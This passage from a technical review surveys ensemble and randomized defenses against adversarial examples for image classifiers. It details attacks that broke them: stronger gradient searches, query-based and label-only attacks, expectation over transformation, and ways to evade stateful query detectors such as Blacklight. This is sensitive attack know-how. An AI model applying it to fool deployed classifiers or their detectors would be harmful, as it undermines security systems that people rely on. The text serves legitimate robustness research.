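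Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* for combining many weak defenses. They trained up to 72 classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation, shifting or compression, and combined their outputs. In most cases, adding classifiers lowered the error rate under attacks that ignored the defense, and mixing different kinds of alteration worked better than using many versions of one kind. When the attacker knew the whole system, the ensemble's error rate was 10% to 20% below that of an unprotected model at all but the weakest setting, and building each adversarial example took about five times as long.

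The white-box test, however, used the one-step attack from the panda example, which is much weaker than the searches described above. A fivefold delay is also small for a system with dozens of members. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) presented adaptive attacks against ensembles built on such image alterations and concluded that these ensembles are less robust than expected.

Similar results hold outside image recognition. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested twelve detectors for malware, network intrusions and spam. They found that ensembles were not reliably more robust than single models and that adaptive attacks easily beat simple ensemble defenses. They say that their own method, which trains on a weighted mixture of attacks, resists adaptive attackers. That claim deserves little weight until others have tried to break the method, because designers' own tests have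 often been too weak.

### What a broken defense proves about the next one

Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the system, measuring how much the image was changed and confirming the mistake. Fort found the error in the first evaluation by checking the size of the perturbations, and the evaluators now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and testing them against the original defense with a separate program. If an attack passes that check, the defense's claimed robust accuracy is too high, even if there were good reasons to expect the defense to work.

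This doesn't prove that a different combination will fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they broke may still have merit. The evaluators of the 2024 defense point out that adversarial training, now the most trusted empirical defense, came from revisiting an idea that earlier researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed.

The record is still strong evidence about how future defenses will fare. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before knowing whether the attacks would succeed, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. The attacks broke all thirteen. The same calculation as for an image that fools several models gives a 14 in 15 chance that the next defense will be broken too. The true figure could be lower if designers learn from the attacks, or higher if new defenses mostly recombine old parts.

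Replacing a complicated aggregation rule with a plain average worked against both EMPIR and the 2024 defense, so anyone proposing a new rule should try that attack first. Tramèr and colleagues give another check that requires no knowledge of the defense. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should eventually succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the search is failing, and the accuracy measured at smaller perturbation budgets is little evidence of robustness.

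## Attacks on ensembles trained to differ from one another

The networks in the specialists defense and in EMPIR were meant to fail on different images, but nothing in their training rewarded this. The natural response to the failure of these defenses is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes each network for resembling the others. Methods that do this differ mainly in what they count as resemblance.

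### How the methods push members apart

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) bases its measure of diversity on the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong labels. If two members both give "cat" 70%, for example, one might spread the other 30% over "dog" and "fox", and the other over "truck" and "ship". The paper treats each member's wrong-label probabilities as a vector, scales it to length 1, and measures diversity as the squared volume that the vectors span. This is 0 if two vectors coincide and 1 if all are at right angles. Because probabilities can't be negative, two vectors are at right angles only when no wrong label gets probability from both members. If an attack pushes one member towards "dog", the others should then give "dog" little probability, while all of them can still agree on "cat".

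The diversity term can't work alone, because a member could satisfy it by putting all its probability on the correct label. Pang and colleagues prove that adding only this term leaves the best solution unchanged, so they also reward the ensemble for spreading out its average prediction.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared gradients instead. Their penalty is

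log Σ exp( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) ),

where gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image and the sum runs over all pairs of members. It is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two gradients, so it mostly penalizes the most similar pair. They tested it on ensembles of five small networks, using CIFAR-10 images and surrogates with the same design and training data. At a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, the strongest of their transferred attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. They claimed protection only against transferred attacks.

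*PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same idea to the gradients of every hidden layer and combined the members' predictions by majority vote.

Verma and Swami made the members differ by giving each one a different task. As Tramèr and colleagues describe the method, each label gets a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and each member learns to predict one position in it. One member might have to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The ensemble returns the label whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. Ten labels need at least four members, and extra members let the ensemble correct errors. If every two codewords differ in at least five positions, the correct one is still the closest when two members are wrong, so the attacker has to fool at least three.

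### Two of these ensembles under a stronger attack

Tramèr and colleagues included the ensembles of Pang and colleagues and of Verma and Swami among the thirteen defenses they tested. They took the strongest version of Pang and colleagues' ensemble, which had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Two of its published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. An attack that started from the original image also tended to beat an otherwise identical attack that started from a random point nearby, although random starts usually help.

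The designers' gradient attacks had taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original image, such an attack can move a pixel to the limit only if all ten steps push it the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
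| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different search on the remaining images | 5% |
| That search repeated | 0% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came from running an ordinary attack for more steps, up to 250, after which further steps made no difference. The designers had also used several attacks, but three of them were nearly the same method and were likely to fail together. Adversarial examples still existed for every image that the ensemble still classified correctly. To find them, Tramèr and colleagues started from a version of the image altered by up to fifteen times the perturbation budget, which the ensemble misclassified. They then moved it along the decision boundary towards the original until it was within the budget.

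The error-correcting ensemble is a clearer case of gradient masking. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, half the brightness range. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform mid-grey. A classifier must give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common labels its accuracy can be at most 10%. The attack that left 40% accuracy therefore missed many adversarial examples. The designers cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have dropped to 10% or less at a budget of 0.5.

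The fault was in the arithmetic. Each member passed its raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm to combine the members, and the attack's loss took another. A raw score of 20 becomes 0.999999998, which is stored as exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Small changes to the image then appear to have no effect, so the gradient vanishes. This left the attack without a direction to follow, even though the members were no harder to fool.

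Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and used a loss that compares raw scores directly. This reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and kept any successful image found along the way, which reduced accuracy to under 5%. They left as an exercise whether it would have helped to reject every image whose outputs don't exactly match a codeword.

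### Why different gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical reason why perpendicular gradients alone don't stop transfer. As with Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, the decision boundaries can still nearly touch, provided they are jagged. For a targeted attack with perturbations of length at most ε, the paper proves that the chance of both networks giving the attacker's label is at most

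(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the smallest loss either network has for the attacker's label on an unaltered image. B limits the length of the gradients, β limits how fast they change, and S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients on any input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive, so it may not apply to ordinary networks at useful perturbation budgets.

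In the formula, S has little effect by itself. Changing the gradients from identical (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0) lowers the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71, while halving B halves the whole term. The training method therefore penalizes both the cosine and the length of the gradients, taking the length at the worst point found in a small neighbourhood of each image.

An ablation in *TRS* also shows how gradient masking can arise. The ensemble trained with only the gradient-similarity penalty kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack at a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against 50 steps of PGD at 0.01. The ensemble trained with both penalties kept 44.2% against the one-step attack, and 50.5% against PGD at 0.01 but only 15.1% at 0.02. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore have favored the weaker defense.

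Smoothness alone doesn't help much either. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how quickly each member's output can change made each one more robust but also made them more alike. Adversarial examples then transferred more easily among them, which limited the robustness of the whole ensemble. The paper proposes a way to reduce this transfer and claims better resistance to black-box attacks and random noise.

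### Training members on each other's weaknesses

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea that networks share adversarial examples because they learn the same non-robust features. The method slightly alters a picture of, say, a dog until one member's inner layer responds as it would to a cat, then trains the other members to label the altered picture "dog". Every member takes its turn, so each learns to avoid relying on the patterns that fool the others. Adversarial training would teach a member to withstand attacks on itself, but this method lets a member keep its own weaknesses as long as the others don't have them.

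This largely prevented transfer within the ensemble. With three members and a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% under Pang and colleagues' method. Under Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

Yang and colleagues then attacked whole ensembles in three ways: with examples built on ordinary ensembles, with examples built on separate ensembles trained by the same defense, and directly, with full knowledge of the target. In the two transfer tests, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 of its altered versions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of eight small networks on CIFAR-10 at 0.03. Dashes mark unreported tests.

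| Training method | Unaltered images | Built on ordinary ensembles | Built on the same defense | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Diverse wrong-label predictions | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Low gradient alignment | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training of the whole ensemble | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
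| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

Diversity training can therefore protect against an attacker who has only ordinary surrogates. The protection halves when the attacker knows the method and trains a copy, which is the least access an attacker would have under Carlini and colleagues' rule. It almost disappears when the attacker also has the weights. Yang and colleagues say that their method relies on adversarial training to defend against white-box attacks.

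Better resistance to transfer doesn't reliably improve resistance to direct attacks. When Yang and colleagues allowed larger alterations during training, the accuracy of an eight-member ensemble on transferred examples rose from 63.6% to 71.3%, but its accuracy under a direct attack at 0.01 fell from 57.9% to 52.4%. They suspect that examples still transferred between a few pairs of members. In one ensemble of five, 79% of the examples built on the second member fooled the fourth.

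The accuracies measured under direct attack are probably too high. For the method of Pang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues measured 9.3% accuracy with three members at a perturbation size of 0.01, where Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% on the original networks. Yang and colleagues found that running their attack for up to 1,000 steps lowered their own ensembles' accuracy by at most a further 1.2 points. This doesn't rule out a stronger attack, because Tramèr and colleagues' search had also stopped improving, at 10% accuracy, before a different search reduced it to 0%.

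The table also shows a sign of masking. The ensemble with diverse wrong-label predictions scored 2.5% under the direct attack but 0% on examples transferred from ordinary ensembles. A direct attacker could have used those same examples, so the direct search must have missed some. Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts per image, which was 30 in the transfer test and only five in the direct test.

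### Whether extra members help

Under a direct attack with perturbation size 0.01, going from three members to eight raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ensemble only from 1.1% to 2.8%. The same change raised the accuracy of a DVERGE ensemble from 37.4% to 56.5%, so the extra members did help when the ensemble was trained for diversity.

Going from three to eight DVERGE members raised the perturbation budget an attacker needs by a factor of only about 1.4. Eight members kept 26.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, and interpolating between the measured budgets, three would keep the same accuracy at about 0.014. For perpendicular linear members, the averaging formula gives a factor of 1.6, though for a different measure of distance. At a budget of 0.05, the eight members kept 0.5% accuracy.

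Adding members can also weaken the defense against transfer. With Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, accuracy on adversarial examples from ordinary ensembles at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 39.8% with three members to 21.7% with eight. This may be because the penalty must keep 28 pairs of gradients apart instead of three.

### Adversarially trained ensembles and single models of equal cost

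The adversarially trained ensembles in the table had the highest direct accuracy, but an ensemble of eight networks also costs about eight times as much to run as one of them. A fair test gives the single model the same resources. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, ran such a test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compared three adversarially trained systems with roughly the same number of parameters:

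- one wide network
- two narrower networks trained separately, with their predictions averaged afterwards
- two narrower networks trained together, using adversarial examples built against their average

The pair trained together was the most robust, and the researchers conclude that the advantage came from training the ensemble as a whole. Averaging two separately adversarially trained networks did not give the same advantage. The researchers attacked the models with up to 500 steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. Using another network to choose the averaging weights for each image worked about as well as a plain average.

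This is the best evidence in favour of combining models, but it is narrower than the title suggests. Two networks trained together on attacks against their averaged output are in effect one network with two separate halves. The result supports building a network that way, but not adding calls to models that already exist. In the same study, ordinary ensembles sometimes resisted short attacks, but their robustness was close to 0% against longer ones. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 points in all the systems that used it.

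More recent work has moved towards training the ensemble as a whole. *Learning from Peers* (2025) criticizes DVERGE and similar methods for fixing each member's weaknesses while ignoring those of the ensemble. It trains the members adversarially on a shared objective, with a separate optimizer for each, and reports less transfer between members than with rival methods. *CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certified robustness. It reports that a geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying members, gave higher certified accuracy at small perturbations, while fixed weights were more reliable at larger ones. *CEAR* and *TRS* both report gains over earlier ensembles, but these comparisons don't settle whether one larger network would have used the same computation better.

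Adding members may help little, even with joint adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained their ensembles against attacks on the whole ensemble, much as Grefenstette and colleagues had. At 0.03, accuracy under direct attack was 48.2% with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. These networks were much smaller than those in the equal-cost test. That test used only two members, so we can't tell from it whether its advantage would have grown with more.

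## Attacks that only query the combined system

The direct attacks on ensembles by He, Tramèr and their colleagues used the members' weights. A query attacker does not need the weights, or even need to know that the system is an ensemble. Whatever the aggregation rule, the system returns one answer for each image, so an attacker can treat a system of 25 models as a single function. The attacker only has to evaluate that function many times, and the defender's computers run the models for each query.

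Query attacks are either score-based, using the confidence scores the system returns with its answer, or decision-based, using only the label.

### Searching with confidence scores

The simplest score-based method changes one number in the image slightly and sees how the scores respond. If J is the attacker's loss, computed from the returned scores, and eᵢ is a change to input number i alone, then

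∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [ J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

for a small step h. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates the gradient this way and then runs an ordinary gradient attack on the estimate, as Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe. Each input number costs two queries, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

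NES, from 2018, changes all the numbers at once in random directions. For n random directions u₁ to uₙ, the estimate is

g = (1/2σn) Σ [ J(x + σuₖ) − J(x − σuₖ) ] uₖ

where σ sets the size of the random changes. A direction that raises the loss a lot gets a large weight, and one that makes no difference gets almost none. The attacker then runs PGD with g in place of the true gradient. With 50 directions per step and 100 steps, this takes 10,000 queries.

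With n = 50 random directions and an image of d = 3,072 numbers, the cosine between g and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), or 0.13. But the errors of successive steps point in different random directions and partly cancel. If the system is linear, the total movement after 100 steps has a cosine of about 0.79 with the true gradient, so the attacker has to move the image only 1.3 times as far as someone who has the weights. On an ImageNet photograph, the same 10,000 queries give a cosine of only 0.18, and reaching 0.79 would take about 490,000. Real attacks such as QEBA can do better by drawing their random changes from a smaller set of directions.

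This calculation doesn't depend on the number of models behind the interface. Averaging 25 linear models may increase the distance to an error, as in the earlier formula, but finding the direction takes as many queries as it does for one model.

Square Attack picks a random square in the image, changes the pixels inside it within the budget, and keeps the change if the scores move in the direction the attacker wants. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the attack doesn't estimate a gradient, it can also work against defenses that mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds its final scores extremely finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but an attacker can still compare the scores of two nearby images to find which direction to move in.

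### Searching with labels alone

A label changes only at a decision boundary, so an attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from a small change to an ordinary image. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image the system already misclassifies and work back towards the original. Boundary Attack (2018) does this with a random walk. At each step it proposes a small random move that brings the image closer to the original overall, keeps the move if the system still misclassifies the image, and otherwise tries another.

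HopSkipJump makes better use of each query. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe its three repeated steps:

1. It finds the boundary on the line between the original and the misclassified image by binary search. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries narrow it to a thousandth.
2. It sends random variations of the image at the boundary and notes which ones the system gets wrong. Averaging the directions that led to errors, minus those that didn't, estimates the gradient there.
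3. It steps in that direction, choosing the step size by trial, and starts again from the new image.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that Boundary Attack was query-inefficient and that much later work has tried to reduce the number of queries. One approach is to treat the distance from the original image to the decision boundary as a function of direction and search for the direction in which it is shortest.

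These attacks can be used against any aggregation rule, including the strictest, under which an ensemble answers only when all its members agree. An attacker who wants such an ensemble to label a picture of a dog "truck" can start from a real picture of a truck, which all the members should label "truck", and move it towards the dog picture in steps, keeping only the steps after which the system still answers "truck". The attack stops when every further step leads to a rejection or another label. The aggregation rule determines how close the attacker can get to the dog picture, and the attack succeeds if the remaining distance is within the perturbation budget.

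Majority voting makes score-based attacks harder. If a system of 25 members returns the share of votes for each label, the shares move in steps of 4 percentage points, and a small change to the image will often flip no votes. The attacker can make larger changes or switch to a decision-based attack.

### What the defender pays

If an attack takes 10,000 queries and the ensemble has 25 members, the defender runs 250,000 model calls, while the attacker sends the same 10,000 images as against a single model. In a white-box attack, the attacker would have to run all 25 members at every step, so keeping the weights secret shifts that computation to the defender.

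The defender can pass on the cost of running the extra members by charging users for each model call. At a hypothetical one cent per call, an attack that needs 10,000 answers would cost $2,500 against a 25-member ensemble, instead of $100 against a single model. But honest users would pay 25 cents per answer instead of one, and the attack would still cost 10,000 times as much as an honest answer, whatever the ensemble's size. Extra members therefore help against an attacker with a fixed amount of money, but they don't increase the number of queries the attack needs. That number would rise only if each answer gave the attacker less information, or if adversarial examples within the perturbation budget became rarer.

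### Tests on published ensembles

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine published defenses against attackers without access to the weights, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes. Three of the defenses were ensembles. Pang and colleagues' ensemble trains its members to differ in their predictions for the wrong labels, and a second uses error-correcting codes. The third, Buffer Zones, applies a different fixed, secret transformation to the image for each member and rejects the image unless all the members agree.

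Their attacker trained a surrogate on the defense's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues had done, and built adversarial examples on it. They didn't use the attacks described above because they expected even slight randomness in a defense to defeat those attacks. The strongest version of the surrogate attack used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and four rounds of labelling, which takes at least 200,000 queries. Against an ensemble of eight models, that is at least 1.6 million model calls. The attacker can then use the finished surrogate to build any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

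For comparison, they also trained a surrogate on the original labels, without querying the defense. The table shows the share of untargeted adversarial examples that failed to fool each system on CIFAR-10, under the attack that was most effective against the undefended network. For Buffer Zones, a rejected image counts as a failed attack.

| Defense | Members | Accuracy on unaltered images | Surrogate trained without queries | Surrogate trained on the defense's answers |
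|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Diverse wrong-label predictions | 3 | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| Error-correcting codes | 4 | 89.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| Buffer Zones | 2 | 85.1% | 69.9% | 75.2% |
| Buffer Zones | 8 | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% |

The first two ensembles did only as well as a single undefended network against the surrogate trained without queries, and they did worse once the attacker could query them. Mahmood and colleagues had no good explanation for the poor result of Pang and colleagues' ensemble, which was slightly more accurate than the single network on unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, that ensemble did about as well as no defense.

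Buffer Zones did much better, and the eight-member version stopped most of the adversarial examples. That version also lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images, as one would expect when any member can block an answer.

I would not put too much weight on the 92.6%, however. Query access made the attack stronger against every other system in the table but weaker against both versions of Buffer Zones. Tramèr and colleagues point out, about a different defense, that an attack adapted to a defense should almost always do better than one that ignores it, so this attack was probably badly adapted. This is probably because Mahmood and colleagues left every rejected image out of the surrogate's training data. They considered this loss of data to the attacker an advantage of rejection, and left open whether an attacker could learn from the rejections. They also did not try an attack that moves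 along the boundary of the region where all the members agree.

*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images* (2020) also reports a favourable result. Its defense gives each member a secret transformation too, but combines the answers by vote. Three black-box attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the ensemble kept more than 95% accuracy on unaltered images, avoiding the loss of accuracy seen with Buffer Zones. These results come only from the designers' own tests, though secret keys can at least satisfy Carlini and colleagues' rule for testing defenses.

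Dong and colleagues ran score-based and decision-based attacks on 16 defended and undefended models, including Pang and colleagues' ensemble, which was one of the eight for CIFAR-10. They plotted accuracy against the number of queries, so a defense that falls after 10,000 queries counts as more resistant than one that falls after 100. Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall. Defenses that randomize their answers generally resisted query attacks better than others, because noise hides the small differences the attacker needs to see.

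Randomness can also make a query attack trivial. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that combines the results of ten random draws for each possible label. They sent it randomly altered digits, and after a few thousand tries its accuracy had fallen below 50%. The alterations mattered little, because the classifier misread 5% to 10% of unaltered digits, a different set on each run. An attacker could therefore resend the same digit until the classifier failed. More draws per answer would fix this by making random errors rarer.

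### Hiding the scores and limiting queries

A defender who returns only the label stops score-based attacks but not decision-based ones, which Tramèr and colleagues say can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough. Hiding the scores therefore makes the attacker use more queries, but the number needed keeps falling. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) treats the label-only setting as the most practical one to study.

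The defender can also limit the number of queries, which will stop some attacks, but attackers with surrogates need fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates' gradients to guess the right direction, then uses queries to correct the guess. It also adjusts each surrogate's weight according to how useful that surrogate proves. The earlier attack that used the target's answers to weight its surrogates needed only 50 queries, or 1,250 model calls against a 25-member ensemble. A limit low enough to stop it would also block many honest users.

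A limit per account is weaker still, because one attacker can open several accounts.

### Detecting repeated queries

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, which honest users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed looking for this pattern. A neural network turns each query into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The system compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and bans the account if their average distance from it is too small. The paper also described a counterattack called query blinding, in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise alters each query to hide its similarity to the others, then estimates what the answer would have been without the alteration.

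*Blacklight* (2020) describes a defense against attackers who use multiple accounts. The system rounds an image's pixel values, computes hashes (short codes) from many segments of the image, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. It rejects any query whose fingerprint closely matches that of a recent query from any account. *Blacklight* reported that no attack succeeded, even with query blinding, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this. The system clears its stored fingerprints once a day, and the paper estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. At one query per day, that is about 1,100 queries, which gives an idea of how few the best attacks already needed against an unprotected classifier.

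Feng and colleagues then broke Blacklight and three similar detectors. An attacker learns from each rejection that two queries were too similar, and so can use the first queries to find out how different they have to be. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with changes of about that size, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects. The researchers adapted six attacks in this way, including NES, Square Attack, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The best of them went from almost no successes to almost 100% against all four detectors, within what the researchers considered a reasonable number of queries. The success rate stayed high when they tried several changes to the detectors.

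If an ensemble rejects images when its members disagree, those rejections could give an attacker similar information about where the disagreements occur. Mahmood and colleagues' attacker discarded this information.

A stricter detector would force the attacker to make larger changes, which reveal the boundary less accurately, but it would also reject more legitimate queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyzes this trade-off mathematically, and *AdvQDet* (2024) calls it poor for all existing detectors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives successive stills from a security camera as an example of legitimate queries that are nearly identical.

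That 2026 paper also discusses detectors that ignore similarity and look for accounts whose queries often fall near a decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have almost equal scores. An ensemble could do this without extra computation, since a 13 to 12 vote already suggests that a query is near the boundary. However, by the time an attacker's queries reach the boundary, the attacker may be close to success.

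Neither kind of detector helps much against an adversarial example built entirely on surrogate models, because the attacker submits it only once and it resembles no earlier query.

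## Defenses that add randomness to the calls

An attacker who queries a system learns from each answer because the system behaves the same way on the next query. Defenders have tried to prevent this by choosing something at random for each call, such as the model that answers, the noise added to the image or the pixels to delete. The attacker can't know the choice in advance, so there seems to be no fixed target.

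Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, however, the attacker knows how the defender makes the random draws, though not what the next draw will be, and can look for an image that fools the defense on most draws.

### Why a fixed random system can still be a target

In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argued for models that keep changing, but did not think randomness alone was enough. He considered an attacker who sends ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that image over and over. A CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies 2% of ordinary images makes its first mistake after about 50 tries. An attacker with 10,000 tries can therefore cause about 9,950 errors, a rate of 99.5%, without altering any image. To hold the rate to 5%, the classifier would have to misclassify only about one ordinary image in 10,000.

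A classifier can instead pick its label at random, with fixed probabilities for each image. The attacker then has to count how often the classifier mislabels each image. But if the correct label isn't the most likely one for some image, the classifier gets that image wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can keep sending it. For this reason Goodfellow called any fixed model, even a random one, a "sitting duck". Randomness protects better against a targeted attack, because with ten labels, the attacker's chosen label can be the most likely one and still come up only a little over 10% of the time.

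Goodfellow recommended models that change while in use. As a toy example, he described a classifier that remembers every image and refuses to answer if it sees one again. This stops the attack above, but it also turns away two honest users who send the same email to a spam filter. It fails completely if the attacker has a copy of the model, finds 10,000 different mistakes in advance and sends each one once. He hoped that later models would change unpredictably enough for the attacker's copy to go out of date.

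### A secret that the defender draws once

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, draw their random numbers only once, when they build the ensemble, and keep them secret like a cryptographic key. For each member, they toss a coin for every label to split the labels into two groups, then train the member to tell the groups apart. The tosses give each label a random codeword. The system picks the label whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs, as Verma and Swami's error-correcting ensemble does, but abstains if too many members disagree with that codeword.

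An attacker who wants a dog labelled "truck" must flip nearly all the members that put dogs and trucks in different groups, without knowing which members those are. Let M be the number of members, r the share that may disagree with the winning codeword, and δ the chance that the attacker's perturbation fails to flip a member that separates the two labels. If r is below δ/2, the paper bounds the attacker's chance of success by

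exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² ).

With δ = 0.5, r = 0.05 and 100 members, the bound is 0.03%. The stated bound leaves out a factor that the proof needs for the number of possible wrong labels, so with ten labels the figure should be about 0.3%. Either way, the chance falls exponentially as the defender adds members, which is much better than the linear toy model gave for averaging.

The guarantee covers an attacker who sends one batch of queries and then chooses a perturbation, but not one who uses each answer to choose the next query. The secret never changes after construction, so label-only search still has a fixed target. Shi and colleagues excluded such attacks because they take at least 10,000 queries.

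The other gap is the assumption that δ stays well above zero for every permitted perturbation. The researchers tested this by training 40 random members on CIFAR-10 and giving them adversarial examples built on an ordinary network. The assumption held for most pairs of labels, but it failed for many images when the target label was "frog". The networks seemed to learn a separate frog detector whichever group frogs were in. Where δ is close to zero, the bound gives no useful guarantee, however many members there are, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can choose "frog".

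### Averaging over the random draws

When the defender makes new draws for each call, the standard counter-method is expectation over transformation. The attacker gives up on fooling a particular draw and tries to fool the system on average. If fᵣ(x) is the output for image x when the random choices are r, then

∇ₓ E[ fᵣ(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x),

where r₁ to rₙ are draws that the attacker makes in the same way as the defender. At each step of the search, the attacker computes the gradient for n draws, moves the image along their average, and starts again with new draws. This multiplies the cost of the search by n.

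Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, a defense that deletes pixels at random, estimates the missing values and classifies the result. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 35% under an attack that ignored the randomness and 15% under one that averaged over 40 random draws per step. The accuracy of a version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although the same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had not averaged over the draws either, so the network had probably been trained against attacks that were too weak.

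An attack has to average over the randomness while it searches for an adversarial example. Another defense blended each image with randomly chosen pictures and averaged the network's scores over 15 blends. Its designers attacked it by averaging several adversarial examples, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step of the search, which left 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% reported for the network without the defense.

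An attacker sometimes needs to optimize against only a few of the possible random choices. One detector of adversarial examples for speech recognition cut each recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length, then compared the transcript of the first part with the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues optimized their attack for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and it also worked for the cuts in between. The median change to the sound rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

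### "The Odds are Odd"

The most computationally demanding of these defenses came from "The Odds are Odd", a 2019 paper by Roth and others. They observed that noise tends to change a network's answer more on adversarial examples than on ordinary images, so their detector compares the network's raw scores for an image with its average scores for noisy copies.

Suppose the network scores an ordinary image 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the noisy copies average 8 and 4.5, so the lead of "cat" shrinks by 1.5. For an adversarial example that the network labels "cat", the scores might be 12 and 1, with averages of 6 and 7 on the noisy copies, so the lead shrinks by 12. The detector rejects the image if the lead over any other label shrinks by more than a threshold, which the designers set to keep false alarms at a fixed rate. One setting used a single kind of noise, while the one that needed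 the most computation used ten kinds and ran thousands of noisy copies of every image through the network. The designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

They had tried an attack that averages over the noise, but with the usual objective, which makes the network as confident as possible in the wrong label. This makes the attack more robust to noise, but it also gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead over the other labels on the image without added noise, which the detector flags. Other attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where the lead is small but noise easily reverses it.

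Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that made the network give the attacked image the same raw scores as an unaltered picture from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks with one kind of noise but only 10% with all ten. It did worse with all ten because more tests produce more false alarms, so the designers had to loosen every threshold. When the researchers also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks. It was then more likely to flag an ordinary image than an adversarial one, so making thousands of calls per answer gave no protection against this attack.

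### Sending the same input again

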